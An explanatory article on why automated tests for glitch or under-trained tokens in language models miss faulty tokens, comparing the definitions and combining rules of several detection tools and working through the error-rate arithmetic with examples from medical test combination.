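# False negatives in automated tests for faulty tokens in language models

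## Tokens, test cases and the two kinds of error

A faulty token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that the model cannot handle correctly. Asked to repeat it, the model may print an unrelated word, reply that it did not hear, or stop mid-sentence. Researchers call such tokens "glitch tokens", or "under-trained tokens" when lack of training is the cause. Since 2023, several research groups have built automated tools that look for these tokens by putting them in short test prompts and checking the model's answers. The tools sometimes flag normal tokens as faulty, and sometimes miss faulty tokens, either by passing them or by never testing them. Statisticians call the second error a false negative or Type II error, and it is the harder one to notice.

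Land and Bartolo (2024) warn in *Fishing for Magikarp* that a faulty token in the input can break an application built on the model, and that an attacker may use one to get around the model's guardrails. A developer who filters known faulty tokens out of the input has no protection against the ones the search missed.

### Where faulty tokens come from

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, often with a leading space. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens, and the list of all the tokens it can produce is called the vocabulary. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers vocabularies of 32,000 entries (Meta's Llama 2), 50,257 (OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003) and 100,260 (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). The model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding,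 for each entry, and it receives only this embedding, not the token's letters.

Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They take a sample of text, find the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, merge it into a new token, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. The sample is usually much smaller than the model's training text and may differ in kind. A string that is frequent in the sample gets its own token even if it is very rare in the training text. In most model designs, the embedding of such a token stays close to its starting value, or moves towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks weights slightly at every training step. Either way, the model has learned next to nothing about the token. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the smaller pieces after a merge, so GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" as well as "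 TheNitromeFan", though the shorter string seldom appears by itself.

The counts in Land and Bartolo fit this account. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, used GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and 200 of the 999 tokens they tested in it were under-trained. GPT-NeoX 20B had a tokenizer built from the same dataset as the model, and the count was 10 of 993. OLMo v1.7, a 2024 model, reused the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with other training data, and the count rose to 178 of 993. The three models differ in more than their data, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the comparison between GPT-NeoX and OLMo is fairly close to one.

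### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins noticed the phenomenon by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They were sorting GPT tokens into groups with similar embeddings and kept finding the same odd strings near the centres of the groups. They found little explanation on the web, so they asked ChatGPT, which repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

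They then ran what was in effect the first automated search. They asked an older OpenAI model (GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta) to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and compared its answers with the originals by pattern matching that ignored case and quotation marks. This left a few thousand suspects. They had ChatGPT repeat these in lists of 50, which cut the number to 374, and divided the remainder into 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The "merely confused" tokens were mostly word fragments, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT returned as "website".

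Readers commenting on Rumbelow and Watkins's post traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members' usernames would have appeared often enough in the tokenizer's sample to get their own tokens. The commenters guessed that OpenAI had later filtered those near-empty comments out of the training text. OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but the problem persisted. In June, Willison (2023) noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 turned " davidjl", probably the username of another r/counting member, into "jndl" or "JDL".

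Since then, detection figures have come mostly from open-weight models released in 2023 and 2024, because many of the tools need access to a model's weights. This is true even of *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), whose ten test models include Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both released in 2024.

### One test, from prompt to verdict

Wu and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-chat, when asked to repeat the string "Mediabestanden" (Dutch for "media files"), answered "hello world". A human reader sees at once that something is wrong, but a program needs a rule. A test case therefore consists of a prompt containing the token and a rule that defines which answers are correct.

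The main test in *GlitchMiner* works as follows. The program takes a token from the vocabulary and inserts it, in quotation marks, into a request to repeat the string. It then writes the beginning of the model's answer itself: "Sure, the string is:" and an opening quotation mark. If the model can copy the token, the very next thing it produces should be that token. The model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary as the next token, and the program picks out the most probable one. In symbols, with t for the token, h(t) for the prompt that contains it and V for the vocabulary, the token fails if

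argmax over v in V of P(v | h(t)) ≠ t

and passes otherwise. An answer that starts with "hello" where "Mediabestanden" should stand is a fail. The prepared opening saves the program from having to search a chatty reply for the string. Li and colleagues get a similar effect by showing the model three solved repetitions first ("Hello", "215" and a run of symbols). Their program scores the answer 1 if it equals the expected string and 0 if it differs.

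### Misses and false alarms

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that is kept until there is enough evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the token is normal, and flagging a token means rejecting that hypothesis. A token is cleared when the tests find too little evidence to reject it, which does not show that the model handles the token well.

Take an invented vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 of them faulty. A faulty token fails any given test with probability 0.8 and a normal one with probability 0.05. If a tool runs one test on every token and flags whatever fails, the expected outcomes are these:

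| | Tool flags the token | Tool clears the token |
|---|---|---|
| **Token is faulty (500)** | true find: 400 | miss (false negative, Type II error): 100 |
| **Token is normal (99,500)** | false alarm (false positive, Type I error): 4,975 | correct clearance: 94,525 |

The sensitivity of a test is the probability that a faulty token fails it, here 0.8. For a whole procedure, sensitivity is the share of all faulty tokens that the procedure flags, which papers on detectors call recall. In the example, the procedure flags 400 of the 500 faulty tokens, so recall is 80% and the other 20% of faulty tokens are misses. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are faulty, here 400 out of 5,375, or 7.4%.

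A tool can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Li and colleagues report precision of up to 99.44% and an average recall of 63.20% for their detector, GlitchHunter. At best, almost everything it flags is faulty, but on average it misses more than a third of the faulty tokens. Accuracy would be a poor guide, since a tool that marked every token in the invented vocabulary as sound would classify 99.5% of them correctly while missing every faulty one.

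Both kinds of error occur in real measurements. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) gave three models a repetition test on 85 tokens already known to be anomalous and, for comparison, on 100 random English words.

| Model | Anomalous tokens failed, of 85 | Ordinary words failed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 67 | 18 |
| GPT-2 XL | 42 | 2 |
| GPT-J | 68 | 0 |

Taken at face value, the results put the test's sensitivity at about 79% on GPT-2 small, 49% on GPT-2 XL and 80% on GPT-J. The GPT-2 XL figure calls for caution because a token can be faulty in one model and normal in another that shares its tokenizer, and Rumbelow and Watkins had seen these tokens behave strangely mainly in GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Land and Bartolo, for example, confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J but did not confirm it in GPT-2. Of the 43 tokens that GPT-2 XL repeated correctly,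 some are presumably faulty tokens that the test missed and others are normal tokens that it correctly passed, but the test result alone can't show which are which.

GPT-J had no failures in 100 trials on ordinary words, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, the test would produce almost 3,000 false alarms over the 99,500 normal tokens of the invented vocabulary.

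### The base rate

False alarms are this common because faulty tokens are rare. Their share of the vocabulary is the base rate, and Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary as severely under-trained. Some models fall outside that range, with counts from 6 of 65,536 tokens in Jamba v0.1 (about 0.01%) to 2,450 of 151,646 in Qwen1.5 32B (1.6%). The base rate also depends on how a fault is defined. Wu and colleagues, who also count milder failures, found 532 faulty tokens in Llama-2-7B-chat (1.7% of its vocabulary), while Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20 in the non-chat Llama 2 7B.

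Write π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and a for the probability that a normal token raises a false alarm. Then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)a)

With a sensitivity s of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate a of 0.05, precision is 1.6% at a base rate of 0.1% and 13.9% at a base rate of 1%. At the invented vocabulary's base rate of 0.5%, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to 0.4% for half of the flagged tokens to be faulty. Raising s to 1 while keeping a at 0.05 would only lift precision from 7.4% to 9.1%.

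Designers notice false positives immediately, because a loose test returns several thousand mostly ordinary tokens, but false negatives don't appear in the output. Designers therefore tend to choose strict rules. Wu and colleagues argue that a single repetition test's result depends too much on the wording of the prompt, so they call a token faulty only if it fails under three different wordings. Land and Bartolo confirm a token only if the model gives it a probability below 1% on each of three prompts.

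A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more faulty tokens. If the tool in the invented example required a token to fail three tests out of three, and if the tests were independent, the expected false alarms would fall from 4,975 to about 12 and the misses would rise from 100 to 244. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens their own verification rejects can still cause incorrect behaviour, which they attribute mainly to the strict threshold and the repetitive prompts.

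### Where a faulty token can be lost

The definition of a fault comes first because it determines which tokens the tool is meant to find. Rumbelow and Watkins set aside 241 "merely confused" tokens because they were looking for something stranger, but someone who needs exact copying would count "bsite" as a loss.

Screening is the first step, which takes little compute and picks the tokens worth testing with prompts. Land and Bartolo test only the 2% of tokens whose embeddings look least trained, so they never prompt the model with a faulty token whose embedding looks ordinary.

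Even when a faulty token is tested, it may pass because the test is too easy. One of Land and Bartolo's prompts shows the model nineteen finished repetitions of the token before asking for the next, which is much more help than a user's message would give. Small details of the prompt can also affect the result. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post found that ChatGPT had trouble with "DragonMagazine" only some of the time, apparently depending on the quotation marks around it.

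Then the program has to grade the answer. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 5% on every prompt, much less than it gives some wrong answer. The token fails every time under the rule in *GlitchMiner* but passes under Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold.

A tool that runs several tests must also combine their results, and the label for a token that passes some tests and fails others depends on how it does so. Li and colleagues set three tasks (repeating the token, spelling it out and counting its characters) and label the token faulty if the model gets any of them wrong. Wu and colleagues would not label a token faulty if it failed two of their three tests and passed the third.

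## What counts as a faulty token, and so as a missed one

A token that a test clears is a miss only if it is faulty, so the number of misses depends on how the tool's designers define a fault. Li and colleagues, Land and Bartolo, and Wu and colleagues each give an exact definition, but the same token in the same model can be faulty under one definition and not under another.

### Three definitions

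Li and colleagues start from a broad idea: a faulty token disrupts the model's grasp of what the token means. To turn this into a number, they imagine giving the model every possible task in every possible wording, and recording 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The "glitch score" is minus the total, so a higher score means a worse token. Since nobody can run every task, they replace the full range with three proxy tasks:

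C(t) = −(R + S + L)

R, S and L are the model's scores for repetition, spelling (with hyphens, as in H-e-l-l-o) and length. A token counts as faulty if C(t) ≥ −2.

A token that passes all three tasks scores −3, the lowest possible score. Each wrong answer raises the score by 1, and the threshold is −2, so GlitchHunter flags any token that fails at least one task. This holds because each task has exactly one prompt. The general formula allows several prompts per task. With two per task, a threshold of −2 would flag only tokens that failed at least four of the six prompts, so anyone who adds prompts also has to change the threshold.

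Li and colleagues describe their use of this rule inconsistently. In the introduction, they say the repetition task found 7,895 faulty tokens among the 182,517 entries of three vocabularies. In the methods section, they say these 7,895 tokens failed at least one of the three tasks. Both statements can be true only if every token that failed spelling or length also failed repetition, which is hard to believe when one of those tasks involves counting letters. It is therefore unclear whether the 7,895 include tokens that the models could repeat but not spell.

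Land and Bartolo measure something else, namely how probable the model considers the token in a text where a normal token should be close to certain. They use three prompts, all of which also work on base models (models that have learned only to continue text, without training as a chat assistant):

- A device repeats its input exactly. This is the prompt with the nineteen finished repetitions.
- An assistant explains what phrases mean. In a worked example, a user asks about "edslfkj" and the assistant replies that "edslfkj" has no meaning it knows of. The user then asks about the token. The explanation itself doesn't matter: the example answer opens by quoting the phrase, so a model that follows the pattern will open by quoting the token.
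- One sentence announces the same phrase repeated indefinitely, and the token follows several times in a row with nothing in between.

On each prompt, the program lets the model generate three tokens and records the highest probability that the tested token reaches at any of these positions. Call this pᵢ(t) for prompt i. The token is faulty if

max over i = 1, 2, 3 of pᵢ(t) < 0.01

Because the rule uses the largest of three numbers, a token counts as faulty only if it stays below 1% on all three prompts. Each prompt has three positions, so a token has nine chances to reach 1% and pass.

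Wu and colleagues write their all-failure rule more openly. They define a failure rate over m prompt templates:

fail(t) = (number of templates on which t is not the most probable next token) / m

With m = 3, the rate can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and their tool, GlitchMiner, counts a token as faulty if and only if the rate is 1. One template is the request with a prepared answer described above, and they adapted the other two from Land and Bartolo and from Li and colleagues. All three templates test repetition, and none tests spelling or length.

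Land and Bartolo's definition and GlitchMiner's both require a token to fail on every prompt, but they define failure differently. Under Land and Bartolo's, a token fails if its probability is below 1%, while under GlitchMiner's it fails if another token is more probable. When a token's probability is below 1%, another token is almost certainly more probable, so a token that fails by the first definition would nearly always fail by the second on the same prompt. The reverse does not hold, so the 1% definition is narrower. A comparison on Llama 2 7B also suggests this. Wu and colleagues tested the 1,000 tokens that Land and Bartolo's ranking puts first in the chat version, and 100 met the GlitchMiner definition. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20 of 639 in the non-chat version. Chat training and the different number of candidates may each account for part of that gap.

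### One token under all three

A model can copy a token perfectly but be unable to spell it, because it receives an embedding and not letters. It can learn to reproduce the token as a unit without ever having seen text that reveals which letters the token contains. Such a model might also get the token's length right.

| Definition | Result for the imagined token | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | repetition 1, spelling 0, length 1; glitch score −2 | faulty |
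| Land and Bartolo | highest probability close to 1, far above 0.01 | normal |
| Wu and colleagues | most probable next token on every template; failure rate 0 | normal |

Suppose a tool runs only repetition prompts and clears this token. The tool has missed a faulty token under the definition that includes the spelling task, but has correctly cleared a normal one under the other two, even though the model, prompts and answers are the same.

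A model may copy a token correctly under two wordings and garble it under a third. GlitchMiner does not count such a token as faulty, because it requires failure under all three. The 1% rule does not count it either, provided that the token's probability reaches 1% on at least one prompt. GlitchHunter uses only one wording of the repetition task, so its verdict depends on whether that wording is the one that causes trouble.

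All three procedures would also miss some faults. Li and colleagues introduce the subject with an example in which OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, asked about "TheNitrome", started to discuss curry dishes, although Nitrome is a game studio. The model's task there is to explain what the token means, which is not one of their three proxy tasks. Land and Bartolo do use a prompt about meanings, but they only check whether the model quotes the phrase. A token that a model could copy, spell and measure but consistently misunderstood would therefore pass all three procedures. It would still be faulty by the broad idea behind the glitch score, which covers all tasks, so clearing it would be a miss.

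### Hard cases

Whether " SolidGoldMagikarp" counts as faulty depends on the model. Land and Bartolo confirmed it in GPT-J and in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, but not in GPT-2, though all three use the same tokenizer. A list of faulty tokens made for GPT-J will therefore include some false alarms when applied to GPT-2, and a list made for GPT-2 would omit tokens that are faulty in GPT-J.

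The GPT-2 result also has two possible explanations. GPT-2 may have learned " SolidGoldMagikarp" properly, or it may handle the token badly but still give it a probability of 2% on one of the prompts, which would be enough to clear it. The token's absence from the confirmed list doesn't show which explanation is true.

What counts as a missed token depends on the model's tokenizer. Using the published tokenizer for Claude 2, Land and Bartolo picked out some likely faulty tokens and confirmed several of them in Claude 2.1. None caused trouble in the Claude 3 models, which apparently have a different tokenizer. If the new tokenizer splits such a string into several familiar pieces, the old token no longer exists, even when the string appears in the user's text, so a tool that finds no fault has not missed anything.

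AI21's Jamba v0.1, released in 2024, has a special token that marks the start of a text. The token's embedding indicates that it appeared in training, but in verification Land and Bartolo found that its highest probability was about 10⁻⁸, a millionth of their threshold. They note more generally that some tokens occur only in a model's input, so the model learns to process them but not to produce them, which would explain such a result. They also suspect that Jamba's unusual architecture makes its probabilities more extreme.

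Under the 1% rule alone, this marker is about as faulty as a token can be. But if a faulty token is one that the model cannot handle correctly, that classification looks wrong, because the model only ever has to read the marker at the start of a text. The problem arises because all three tools classify a token by what the model writes. Wu and colleagues avoid it by removing special tokens before the search begins, because these tokens have a reserved function and users don't write them.

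Translation causes a similar problem. Land and Bartolo observed that some models are so biased towards one language, usually English, that they translate a foreign word when they should repeat it. A model that answered "media files" when asked to repeat "Mediabestanden" would fail a copying test, even though the answer shows that it has learned the word. Whether this is a fault depends on the application. The translation would hardly matter in a chat about Dutch websites, but it would break a program that has to return Dutch file names unchanged.

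Leading spaces can also make a normal token look faulty. In a tokenizer's vocabulary, " davidjl" with a space and "davidjl" without one are different strings, so an exact-match check counts one as a wrong answer for the other. But Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark even when the token is normal. GlitchMiner's main template puts the expected token directly after a quotation mark, so a normal token could fail there for this reason alone, though the other two templates give the model another chance to produce it.

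The length task is the weakest part of GlitchHunter's definition. A model that receives no letters has to recall how long each token is, and language models count letters badly even in common words. The right answer may also be open to dispute, since " TheNitrome" has ten letters but eleven characters if the space counts. Li and colleagues apply their definition only where the instructions are clear to both the model and a human reader, but they do not require that the model can do the task with ordinary words, so a failure may reflect the model's poor counting more than a fault in the token. If a model miscounted one normal token in ten, the any-failure rule would flag about 9,950 normal tokens in the invented vocabulary on the length task alone.

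A control group of ordinary words, like the one in Rumbelow and Watkins's repetition test, would help. If the model miscounts ordinary words about as often as suspected faulty tokens of the same length, the task does not distinguish faulty tokens from normal ones.

### The dispute over strict definitions

Wu and colleagues defend the all-failure rule on the grounds that the result of a single repetition test depends heavily on its wording. Two teams using slightly different prompts could produce different lists, and each list would include some normal tokens that failed because of a detail such as a dropped space. A token that fails under every wording is much less likely to have failed because of any particular one.

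Single prompts are still used. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes an exploration of DeepSeek's 128,000-token vocabulary whose simplest check was a single prompt telling the model to repeat a string and nothing else. This check found " Nameeee", which the model sometimes took for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. A failure this obvious doesn't need to be confirmed with a second wording. A person reading the answers can also see when a mismatch is due to a missing space or a stray quotation mark, which an automatic exact-match check cannot do.

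The objection to a strict definition is that it can eliminate misses without the tool finding any more tokens. In the invented vocabulary, a rule that flags only tokens failing all three tests misses 244 faulty tokens, of which about 192 fail two tests, 48 fail one and 4 fail none. If the tool's designers then redefine "faulty" as "fails all three tests", those 244 tokens count as normal, and the tool has no misses among the tokens it tested. It also has no false alarms, because the dozen or so normal tokens that happened to fail every test now count as faulty. The model's behavior hasn't changed, and a user who types one of the 192 tokens will still get a wrong answer under two of the three wordings.

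Supporters of a strict rule can fairly reply that a looser definition would include many normal tokens. In the same example, about 709 normal tokens also fail exactly two of the three tests, and the results can't distinguish them from the 192 faulty ones. This is a good reason not to flag the whole group on the basis of three tests, but it doesn't justify counting every token in the group as normal when estimating how many faults the tool has missed.

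The same problem affects comparisons between tools. Wu and colleagues score GlitchMiner and its rivals by the number of tokens they find that meet Wu and colleagues' own definition, so a tool would get no credit for finding a token that the model can repeat but not spell correctly. The figures fairly measure how well each tool finds tokens that the model consistently fails to repeat, but they do not rank the tools on faults in general.

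Land and Bartolo are more open about the limits of their definition. They acknowledge that tokens their prompts reject can still cause incorrect behaviour, which implies that "faulty" means more than failing the prompts. They also note that the embeddings sometimes predict a token's behaviour in ordinary use better than the prompts do. Their account establishes that the prompts miss some faulty tokens, but they do not say how many.

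Grading faults by severity can soften the dispute. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) presents a method for models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. The method looks for tokens on which the model's one-token predictions have low confidence, and it detected 413 major and 65 minor anomalies in GPT-4's token set. Counting only the major anomalies as faults would drop 65 of the 478 tokens, or about 14%, but readers can see that choice in the published grades, whereas a yes-or-no definition would have hidden it.

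Another way to define a faulty token is to start from what users need the model to do. Land and Bartolo came close to this when they tested closed models, whose weights they could not inspect. They asked each model to reformat Python code containing a list of passwords, some of which included suspected tokens, and to copy every password exactly because the application would otherwise break. The model did not have nineteen worked examples to help it, and a single altered password would have been a real failure for the user. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the suspected tokens, and sometimes could not distinguish their wrong output from the original afterwards.

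Land and Bartolo also report that this prompt avoided false positives more clearly than other formats they tried. If that holds up, a test can resemble ordinary use without flagging many normal tokens, and designers would have less need for a strict rule to limit false positives. But they ran the password test only on tokens already selected as suspect and give no error rates for it over a whole vocabulary.

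## How the number of tests and the combining rule set the miss rate

Suppose 500 of the 100,000 tokens in the invented vocabulary are faulty by a tool's definition, regardless of their test results. If the tool runs three tests on every token, it will miss about 4 of those 500 under one combining rule and about 244 under another, even with the same prompts and the same answers from the model.

### The formulas

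Let p be the probability that a faulty token fails a single test, and q the probability that a normal token does. In the example, p = 0.8 and q = 0.05. The tool runs m tests on each token. The formulas assume that the tests are independent given the token's true state, so a faulty token that passes the first test is as likely to fail the second as one that fails the first. Real prompts are often too similar for this to hold, so the results are more useful as a reference point than as a forecast.

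The any-failure rule misses a faulty token only if the token passes every test. It raises a false alarm unless a normal token passes every test:

miss rate = (1 − p)ᵐ

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

The all-failure rule misses a faulty token as soon as it passes one test, and raises a false alarm only if a normal token fails them all:

miss rate = 1 − pᵐ

false-alarm rate = qᵐ

Under the k-of-m rule, what matters is the number of tests a token fails, and with independent tests this number follows a binomial distribution. The rule misses a faulty token that fails fewer than k tests:

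miss rate = sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of C(m, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ

false-alarm rate = sum over j from k to m of C(m, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ʲ

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m tests the token fails. Setting k = 1 gives the any-failure rule, and k = m gives the all-failure rule. If the tests have different sensitivities p₁, p₂, …, pₘ, the any-failure rule misses a fraction (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ) of the faulty tokens, and the all-failure rule misses a fraction 1 − p₁p₂…pₘ.

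### Three tests, then ten

With three tests, a faulty token passes all of them with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the any-failure rule misses 4 of the 500 faulty tokens. A normal token fails at least one test with probability 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143. This produces about 14,190 false alarms, so only 3.4% of the flagged tokens are faulty.

The all-failure rule flags a faulty token with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a sound one with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, which gives the 244 misses and roughly 12 false alarms above. About 95% of the tokens it flags are faulty.

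Under a two-of-three rule, a faulty token is missed if it fails no tests (probability 0.008) or exactly one (3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.096). The miss rate is therefore 10.4%, or 52 tokens. About 721 normal tokens also fail two or more tests, so precision is 38%. The rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single test.

The table extends the calculation to other numbers of tests. Each cell gives expected misses, then expected false alarms. Under the rule in the middle column, a token must fail more than half of its tests to be flagged (two of three, three of five, six of ten).

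| Tests per token | Any-failure rule | More than half | All-failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 4,975 | 100 / 4,975 | 100 / 4,975 |
| 3 | 4 / 14,191 | 52 / 721 | 244 / 12 |
| 5 | 0.2 / 22,509 | 29 / 115 | 336 / 0.03 |
| 10 | below 0.001 / 39,926 | 16 / 0.3 | 446 / below 0.001 |

Whether adding tests reduces misses therefore depends on the combining rule. Under the all-failure rule, going from three tests to ten reduces the number of faulty tokens found from 256 to 54. Under the any-failure rule, the same ten tests find nearly every faulty token, but they also flag two in five normal tokens, so someone has to sort through more than 40,000 entries.

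If GlitchHunter's three prompts were doubled without adjusting its threshold, a token would be flagged only if it failed at least four of the six prompts, rather than any one of three. With the example's p and q, the misses would also rise, from 4 to 49.

Both errors shrink in the middle column because p is above one half and q is below it, so most faulty tokens fail more than half of their tests and most normal tokens fail fewer. This result depends on the value of p. If a faulty token failed each test with probability 0.5, close to the 49% that Rumbelow and Watkins's figures give for GPT-2 XL at face value, a two-of-three rule would miss half of the faulty tokens, as many as a single test. At 0.4, it would miss 65%, against 60% for a single test. Faults that are hard to trigger therefore need a lower k. The any-failure rule still works at p = 0.5, but it needs seven tests to bring the miss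 rate below 1%, and with that many tests it flags about 30,000 normal tokens.

### The same rules in medicine

Much of this arithmetic comes from the medical literature on combining several imperfect tests for one disease. A positive medical result corresponds to a failed test case here, and a sick patient to a faulty token. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists the any-failure rule as the "OR" or "believe the positive" rule and the all-failure rule as the "AND" or "believe the negative" rule. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) includes COVID-19 surveys that used each rule. A nationwide survey in Slovenia combined two tests with the AND rule, and one in Santiago, Chile, combined four with the OR rule.

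Fanshawe and colleagues trace the k-of-m rule to two papers by Lau, which followed much earlier work by Nissen-Meyer. Lau took the accuracy of a single test as known and looked for values of m and k that would keep both error rates within chosen limits. The same method works for tokens. If a team will accept at most 5 misses and 100 false alarms in the example vocabulary, it needs nine tests per token and should flag any token that fails at least four. That gives an expected 1.5 misses and 64 false alarms. Eight tests fall just short, with 5.2 expected misses at k = 4. These figures assume that the tests are independent, which may make nine of them much harder to write.

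Medical writers also distinguish parallel testing, in which every patient takes every test, from series testing, in which the first result determines whether a second test is given. Some authors use these terms for the combining rule instead of the order of testing. In *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection*, a study of dairy herds, "serial reading" means that both tests must be positive and "parallel reading" means that one positive is enough.

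Running the tests one at a time instead of all together doesn't change the verdicts. Once a token passes a test under the all-failure rule, or fails one under the any-failure rule, later tests can't change the result, so the tool can stop. Böttcher and colleagues show that testing in series has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as running the full set, at a lower cost.

The all-failure rule misses the most faulty tokens, but it also needs the fewest prompts when the tests are run in series. Running all three tests on every token of the example vocabulary takes 300,000 prompts. In series, the all-failure rule needs only about 106,000, because 94,625 tokens pass the first test and need no further testing. The any-failure rule still needs about 284,000, because nearly all tokens are normal and must pass every test before the tool can clear them. By a formula in Böttcher and colleagues,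 the all-failure rule needs fewer second tests whenever less than 60% of the vocabulary is faulty, which covers every realistic case.

In GlitchMiner, Wu and colleagues run their main template first and try the other two only on tokens that fail it. This is sensible under their rule, but tokens that pass the main template have no results for the other two, so readers can't work out how many more tokens a two-of-three rule would have flagged.

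A k-of-m rule also counts every test equally, which wastes information when some tests are better than others. Böttcher and colleagues compared all 256 ways to combine three yes-or-no results into one verdict for three COVID-19 antigen tests. The tests had median sensitivities of 74.8%, 68.1% and 68.7%, and the third had a median false-positive rate of zero. A majority rule would catch about 79% of infections. One of the best rules they found gives a positive verdict if the third test is positive or the first two both are. If the tests are independent, this rule catches 84.6% of infections with the same false-positive rate as the majority rule, 0.003%.

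A token tester could do something similar. It might flag a token after a single failure on a prompt that almost no normal token fails, such as a well-designed password test, but count failures on a noisy length task only in combination with other failures.

### What holds without independence

Some of these results survive when the tests depend on one another. Let Fᵢ be the set of tokens that fail test i. After m tests, the any-failure rule has flagged the union of these sets, and one more test gives

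(F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₘ) ∪ Fₘ₊₁ ⊇ F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₘ

because joining another set to a union cannot remove anything from it. The all-failure rule flags the intersection, and

(F₁ ∩ … ∩ Fₘ) ∩ Fₘ₊₁ ⊆ F₁ ∩ … ∩ Fₘ

because intersecting with another set cannot add anything.

Adding a test under the any-failure rule therefore never increases misses or reduces false alarms. Under the all-failure rule, it never reduces misses or increases false alarms. The proof uses no probabilities, so it applies to good tests, bad tests and exact copies of earlier tests. It assumes that the tool keeps its earlier results, because if the tool reruns every test and the model's answers vary between runs, a token that failed last time may pass this time. It also assumes that the list of faulty tokens stays fixed, so it doesn't apply if designers redefine a fault each time they add a test.

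Under the k-of-m rule, adding tests never removes tokens from the flagged set if k stays the same, and never adds tokens to it if k goes up by one with each new test. Going from two of three to three of five can do both. A token that failed two of the first three tests and passes both new ones is no longer flagged, while a token that failed one of the first three and fails both new ones becomes flagged. The steady fall in misses in the table's middle column therefore depends on the independence assumption, but the direction of the other two columns does not.

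*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides a large example of a growing any-failure set. To find faulty tokens to repair, the researchers tested all 1.84 million vocabulary entries across ten open-weight models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, on repetition, spelling and length.

| A token is flagged if it fails | Ten models together | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
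|---|---|---|---|
| repetition | 146,079 | 11,733 | 16,884 |
| repetition or spelling | 207,604 | 16,579 | 23,706 |
| repetition, spelling or length | 265,098 | 22,026 | 29,451 |

The last row amounts to 14.4% of all entries. Adding a test to the union cannot lower the count, so the rise from row to row is not evidence that spelling and length are good tests. The increase includes both faulty tokens that repetition missed and normal tokens that the model happened to misspell or miscount, and the totals do not separate the two.

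Tang and colleagues argue that length failures are largely specific to the token, because at least 80 to 88% of each vocabulary passes the length task. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the length task flagged only 57,494 (3.5%) of the 1.63 million tokens that had passed the other two tasks. If the models miscounted 3.5% of normal tokens, that alone would explain the whole increase and still be consistent with the pass rates.

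If Tang and colleagues had used a stricter rule and flagged only tokens that failed all three tasks, they would have flagged at most 146,079 tokens, the number that failed repetition.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

We can bound the number of misses by counting results, even without knowing how the tests depend on one another. Three tests on the 500 faulty tokens give 1,500 results. At a sensitivity of 0.8, 1,200 are fails and 300 are passes.

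The any-failure rule misses a faulty token only if it passes all three tests, so 300 passes allow at most 100 misses. The two-of-three rule misses a token that passes at least two tests, which allows at most 150 misses. The all-failure rule misses a token that passes even one test, so it can miss as many as 300. It must also miss at least 100 of the 500 faulty tokens, because it needs three fails to flag each one and there are only enough fails (1,200) to flag 400.

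In general, a missed token has at least m − k + 1 passes and a flagged one has at least k fails, which gives

1 − mp/k ≤ miss rate ≤ m(1 − p)/(m − k + 1)

where a lower limit below 0 counts as 0 and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. The same counting applies to normal tokens. They produce 14,925 fails over three tests, and each false alarm uses up one, two or three of them, depending on the rule.

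| Rule, three tests | Misses if independent | Possible misses | False alarms if independent | Possible false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-failure | 4 | 0 to 100 | 14,191 | 4,975 to 14,925 |
| Two of three | 52 | 0 to 150 | 721 | 0 to 7,462 |
| All-failure | 244 | 100 to 300 | 12 | 0 to 4,975 |

For the any-failure and all-failure rules, these are the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, which Böttcher and colleagues apply to medical tests of unequal accuracy. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* quotes the two-test version from Pepe's textbook, in which the sensitivity of the "believe the negative" rule is above the sum of the two tests' sensitivities minus 1. If both tests have a sensitivity of 0.8, this lower bound is 0.6.

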